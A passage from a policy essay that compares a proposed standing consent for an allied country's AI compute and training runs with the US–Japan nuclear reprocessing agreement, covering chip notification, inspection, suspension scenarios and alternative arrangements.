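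Notification is also simple in principle. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require countries to update their register of chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. The difficulty is how fast data centres can be built. According to figures cited in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), builders have completed a frontier data centre in about four months. Rokkasho has taken so long to build that American officials had plenty of time to decide how inspectors would monitor it. For a data centre, the two governments would need an inspection plan before the ally ordered the chips.

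### Inspection without an IAEA

According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), an AI inspectorate could certify how much computing a developer used, what type of model it trained, which safety tests it completed and where it may use the model. Like the IAEA, the inspectorate would depend on governments to act on its reports, because states, not inspectors, apply export controls.

The technical means are missing too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals rely on tools that do not yet exist "at governance grade", including meters built into chips and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules. Scher and colleagues would therefore start with on-site inspectors where the chips are. The inspectors would see all the training code and data, which many companies would regard as trade secrets.

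An ally would probably accept this more readily than a rival. The supplier could start by sending its own inspectors, much as India lets American officials inspect security at its new reprocessing plants. Hatz also cites a 2023 study by Mauricio Baker, who thought verification could become manageable if inspectors focused on chips and governments developed the methods in advance.

Timely warning would be harder to achieve than it is for plutonium. An H100 can do about 10^15 calculations a second. At half that speed, a listed site with 10,000 of them would reach the permitted 10^24 calculations in just over two days and ten times that ceiling in about 23 days. The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of separated plutonium within a month, so inspectors working to that schedule might not find out about a forbidden model until the ally had finished training it. They would have to watch the site continuously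 and recognize within a day or two that a run had passed its declared size.

### What the ally could not give back

Returning plutonium reduces a country's stock, but an ally could return an AI model and still have a copy. It could promise that it had deleted all remaining copies, but inspectors would have no sure way to confirm this.

Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can recall models whose weights are already public. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 calculations and had published the weights of many of them. Their draft would let people keep using these models and would limit only further training, to 10^23 calculations. A bilateral consent would need a similar rule, because the supplier could restrict the ally's future training but could not take back models the ally already had.

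Chips are different. The ally could ship them back or seal them under supervision, and the supplier could pay their market value, as the United States must for returned nuclear items. It would also matter less if the ally kept them, because chips fail and newer ones outperform them, whereas most of Japan's plutonium is plutonium-239, which has a half-life of about 24,000 years.

### If the supplier suspends consent in year five

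Suppose the ally has three full data centres and, in year five, inspectors find that a run declared at 8 × 10^23 calculations used 3 × 10^24. The ally calls it an accounting error. Talks fail, and the leading power suspends its consent.

The ally immediately loses:

- its permission to start medium-sized runs without asking;
- deliveries of new chips;
- computing power rented in the supplier's country, and restricted models used over the internet, if the supplier's government orders its companies to cut them off.

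Over the next few years it also loses:

- working chips, as old ones fail and it cannot replace them;
- its position relative to other countries, which keep buying faster chips;
- some of its engineers and customers, who go where the computing power is.

It keeps:

- every model it has trained or downloaded, including the one that broke the limit;
- the chips that still work;
- its data, buildings and remaining skilled staff;
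- the right to do small training runs, which need no approval.

The suspension removes the ally's permission, but the ally keeps most of its ability for the first months. Its 30,000 chips, working together at half speed, could do another 10^24 calculations in about 19 hours. A government that had decided to ignore the limit would have strong reason to hurry, because the supplier's position would improve as the ally's chips aged. Japan would also keep its plutonium after a suspension, but it could wait much longer without losing its stock.

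Some proposals would let governments shut down each other's AI chips remotely. Finke assumes that governments will not have this power, which seems prudent given the state of the technology. If the leading power did have it, the ally could lose the use of its data centres within minutes, so it would have good reason to demand a strict suspension clause or to buy chips elsewhere.

A sensible ally would prepare for suspension from the first day. In *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026) recommend that Europe do this. They call such preparation "AI latency", and their clearest example is Japan's nuclear industry. They want European governments to learn to adapt openly published models, share data and computing power, keep skilled people, practise switching suppliers, and agree in advance on what would count as a crisis. The aim is for Europe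 to have a "good enough" model of its own if it suddenly loses access to the best ones.

These preparations would be reasonable for the ally but would weaken the supplier's threat. They might also give the ally some bargaining power. An article in War on the Rocks argues that Japan, Germany and the Netherlands are well placed to gain leverage from being able to build a nuclear weapon quickly, as long as the stakes are high and others believe they are not already building one.

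### The case for a standing consent

An ally with a strong AI industry is more likely to accept limits if it can still do useful work within them. Finke similarly argues that states are more likely to break a treaty that leaves them too little freedom, especially when their view of AI's risks and benefits changes quickly.

Japan's experience supports part of this argument. Japan accepted stricter rules on storage and security to get advance consent, so a standing permission can lead an ally to accept better controls. There is much less evidence that it leads to restraint, because Japan would probably have gone without nuclear weapons anyway.

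A standing consent could also reward a good record, although the Japanese and Korean cases suggest that already having a reprocessing plant counts for more. If the leading power gave standing consent for AI to whichever ally had the largest data centres, other countries would rush to buy chips before the limits took effect. To reward a good record instead, it would have to judge allies on conduct such as reporting accurately and protecting model weights from theft.

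The best commercial argument for standing consent is that a dependable supply keeps the ally on the supplier's technology. Supporters of the Japanese agreement made this argument in 1988, and most of Japan's enriched uranium was still under American rights decades later. The argument is stronger for chips, because a power company can store years of fuel while a data centre needs to replace its chips regularly. AI Frontiers adds that export controls give buyers a reason to look for substitutes. Still, South Korea kept buying American nuclear technology without getting Japan's terms, so refusing consent does not always make an ally change suppliers.

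### The case against

Nobody can judge whether a permission will still be justified decades later. GAO raised this objection to the Japanese consent in 1988, and it was supported when the breeder programme failed and the plutonium remained. The objection is stronger for AI, which changes much faster than nuclear technology.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, or 243 (3^5) over five years. At that rate, a run of 10^24 calculations in year five could produce a model that would take about 2.4 × 10^26 calculations today. To hold the ally's models at today's level, the ceiling would have to fall to about 4 × 10^21, which is below the threshold at which monitoring begins under the draft.

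The draft tries to slow this trend by restricting research, but it might not succeed, and progress can also come in jumps. One new design, the transformer, cut the calculations needed by a factor of about seven. The draft therefore lets the head of its technical body change the thresholds in an emergency, with immediate effect for 30 days. A consent modeled on Japan's would prevent this, because neither government could change the terms alone.

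The supplier would also lose leverage, as American officials found when they wanted Japan to reduce its plutonium stock. An AI supplier would have the least leverage just after a large delivery of chips. It could keep some by delivering the chips in yearly batches, which the United States could not do with plutonium that Japan separated itself.

Allies that were left out would demand the same terms. South Koreans have resented Japan's consent for years. More countries can build a data centre than a reprocessing plant, so the demands would probably come sooner with AI. Hatz notes that proposals based on a "club" of advanced states risk creating or deepening global inequality. The supplier would have to either explain why it refused the other allies or approve a programme many times larger than the one it had assessed.

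An exception for one ally would also worry rivals. Lawfare reports that many people in China believe Japan maintains a latent nuclear weapons capability and deeply distrust its commitment to non-proliferation. The United States did not need China's approval for the nuclear consent in 1988, but an agreement limiting AI would hardly work without China, which could refuse the exception or ask for a similar one for its own partner.

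### Would another arrangement work better?

**A leading AI power could apply the same published criteria to every ally.** Any ally could then qualify by accepting inspection, protecting model weights and reporting its training runs. Hatz and her co-author describe one possible criterion, the "if-then commitment", under which developers may continue unless tests reveal a dangerous ability that the parties defined beforehand. In the AI Diffusion rule, by contrast, the United States named the countries it favoured, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls "a small set of close U.S. allies".

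This would answer much of the Korean complaint, since Seoul would know what it had to do. But South Korea already has written conditions for pyroprocessing and is still waiting for consent, partly because Washington has no deadline for a decision. The criteria would need to require Washington to decide within a set time and give reasons for any refusal.

**A jointly run facility** would put the supplier's staff inside the data centre, where they could see what it was being used for. Belfield's partnership suggests a similar arrangement. The United States and the Emirates are already planning a 5-gigawatt AI cluster in Abu Dhabi under joint commitments to protect the technology, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*.

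Finke doubts that many states could run a single global project together, partly because any state whose participation was essential could hold it up. Two allies would find it easier, but they would still have to choose where to put the data centre. The ally could seize a data centre in its own country in a crisis, and the supplier could lock the ally out of one in the supplier's country.

**Guaranteed access without local capability** is the safest choice for the supplier. The ally would use models in data centres run by the supplier's companies and would never hold the weights, so there would be nothing to return. For countries that are not close allies, IFP, which advises on the American AI export programme, prefers offering American-run cloud services to selling hardware alone. It considers these services more secure and harder for customers to leave.

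Those advantages would worry a capable ally because it would have no fallback if the supplier cut it off, the danger Ward-Jackson and McBride want Europe to avoid. The Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing when it had no plants for either, while Japan fought to keep the reprocessing plant it had already built. Guaranteed access would therefore suit a country with little AI industry of its own.

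**Fast case-by-case approval** is close to what GAO recommended for Japan. The ally would describe each training run in advance, and the supplier would have ten working days to object on grounds set out in the agreement. If the supplier did not reply, the ally could go ahead. Officials would judge each run afresh, and the delay would be short compared with the months it takes to prepare a large run. The main risk is that a hostile government would object to everything, so the ally would want an appeal to a neutral panel.

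For an ally with a serious AI industry, a mixture seems best. Any ally that met the published criteria could train models up to 10^23 calculations without asking and would get a fast decision on larger models up to 10^24. The governments would review both numbers every year. They would also set a scale of penalties, giving the supplier options between complaint and suspension. New Lines Institute's *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation* proposes two tiers for the Emirates, based on how often chips are diverted and when.

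The permission would end after five years unless both sides renewed it, whereas Japan's continues until somebody acts to stop it. Finke recommends the same five-year term for a whole agreement limiting AI. An ally that built a data centre would probably have to replace many of the chips within five years anyway, and it could decide whether to buy more once it knew the new terms. That is a reply to an objection the ally might raise, that five years is too short to justify building one.
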